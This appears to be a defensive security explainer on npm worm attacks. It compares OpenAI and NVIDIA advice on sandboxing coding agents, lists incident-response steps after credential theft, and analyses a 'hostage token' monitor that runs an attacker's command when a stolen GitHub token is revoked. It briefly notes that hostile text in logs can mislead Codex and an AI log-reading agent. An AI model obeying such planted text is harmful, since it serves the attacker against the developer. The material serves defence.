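OpenAI says it keeps the logins for Codex and its MCP servers in the operating system's credential store, but it doesn't mention hiding the developer's SSH or cloud keys from commands. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably through a program that issues short-lived tokens. It also recommends deleting and rebuilding long-lived sandboxes on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine, because secrets and old code build up in them.

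OpenAI makes more use of logs, which aren't among NVIDIA's controls. If security software on a workstation flags something Codex did, an AI agent reads the Codex logs to find out what the user asked for, then sends its analysis to the security team. Those logs can contain the same hostile text that misled Codex, so it is sensible that people make the final decision.

Neither document reports how many attacks its approach has stopped. For credential theft, NVIDIA's advice on files, secrets and workspace size is the better guide, and OpenAI's use of logs is a good addition.

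### After a suspected theft

A developer may learn of a theft from a security notice naming a package in the project, or from an install script's attempt to contact an unfamiliar host. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026), published on the SANS Internet Storm Center's site the day after ChainDrop began, explains what to do next. Its advice differs from the usual reaction of cancelling every key at once.

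1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence.
2. Copy the malware's files before deleting anything.
3. Remove the malware, including any background programs and any settings files it added to projects.
4. Cancel the credentials and create new ones, starting with npm tokens, which the worm uses to spread.
5. Look for what the attacker did with them, such as new public repositories, unexpected package releases and strange activity in cloud logs.

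The search for affected machines should cover those that opened a poisoned project as well as those that ran `npm install`, because opening the project could also start the malware. Marinho warns that this endangers security engineers who download the project to investigate it.

Investigators should copy the evidence soon, because the August worm's monitor for the stolen GitHub token deletes itself after 24 hours. The monitor's folder holds the stolen token, a command from the attacker and the time the monitor started. The start time helps investigators decide which logs to search. They should treat the command as text and never run it.

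Uninstalling the package doesn't remove a background program that the malware has already set up. Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine where the malware definitely ran, since a list of known files may be incomplete. The developer should create the new credentials on a different, clean device. Otherwise, leftover malware could steal them too.

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't cancel a stolen key, so GitHub or AWS will go on accepting it. GitHub (2026) lets anyone cancel exposed GitHub tokens in bulk, without logging in, by submitting the tokens. In March it extended this service to tokens issued to apps. An investigator who has copied a stolen token can therefore cancel it from a clean device without waiting for its owner.

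Companies also need to cover former employees' accounts. In The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), the security company CrowdSec links the copying of about 170 private repositories to a token from an earlier npm attack. The token gave access through a former employee's account.

The setup determines how many credentials the developer has to replace. Without a sandbox, the developer has to replace every credential the account could read. The same is true with the default sandbox, even if the developer refused the connection, because the script could have used an approved host or saved the secrets in the project. With the stricter sandbox, the developer only has to replace secrets inside the project. The masked GitHub token didn't leak, but the script could have used it during the session, so the developer still needs to check the token's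 activity.

### Could cancelling a token delete files?

According to The Hacker News, the Tensorlake malware of October 2026 included a "hostage token" component for Windows, which keeps checking whether the stolen GitHub token still works. If the victim revokes the token, the component runs a command supplied by the attacker, which would "likely" start a destructive routine.

Marinho's analysis of the August worm, which builds on research by the security company Socket, supports the first half of this. On macOS and Linux, the monitor tests the token every 60 seconds and runs the attacker's command as soon as GitHub rejects it. But the malware fetches that command at run time, and the attacker can change it. Marinho writes that the command could destroy data, reinfect the machine or do nothing.

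So cancelling a token can trigger an attacker's command. Deletion is a reasonable fear, but neither account shows it happening to a victim. The two accounts cover different versions of the malware, and researchers disagreed about whether the August worm ever started its monitor. The threat is still credible because The Hacker News reports that earlier versions used the same tactic, and Akamai, a web infrastructure and security company, found a background program using the stolen token in the TanStack attack.

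Disconnecting the machine from the network is safe, according to Marinho, because the monitor reacts only to a rejection from GitHub and an offline machine gets no reply. Disconnecting it completely is probably wiser than relying on a company firewall that answers blocked requests with an error, which a crude monitor might mistake for a rejection. Leaving the token unrevoked doesn't remove the risk, because it may expire or somebody else may report it to GitHub, and the monitor should react to either event as it would to a revocation.

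Marinho's order lets the attacker keep using the stolen keys while the victim collects evidence and cleans the machine, and ChainDrop used them at once. Marinho's reasoning also supports a faster order, in which the victim cancels all the credentials from a clean device as soon as every affected machine is offline. This works as long as those machines stay offline until somebody has erased them or removed the monitor. The monitor apparently checks only the GitHub token, so cancelling npm tokens and cloud keys shouldn't trigger it even if a machine is still online.

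The choice is hard when a company doesn't know which machines are infected. Waiting to revoke the token protects the files on those machines but lets the attacker keep using it. If the token can publish packages or change production code, and the workstations are backed up, losing some files is probably the smaller harm.

A sandbox would also have helped here. The monitor has to write outside the project and register itself to start automatically, and even Claude Code's default rules should block both.
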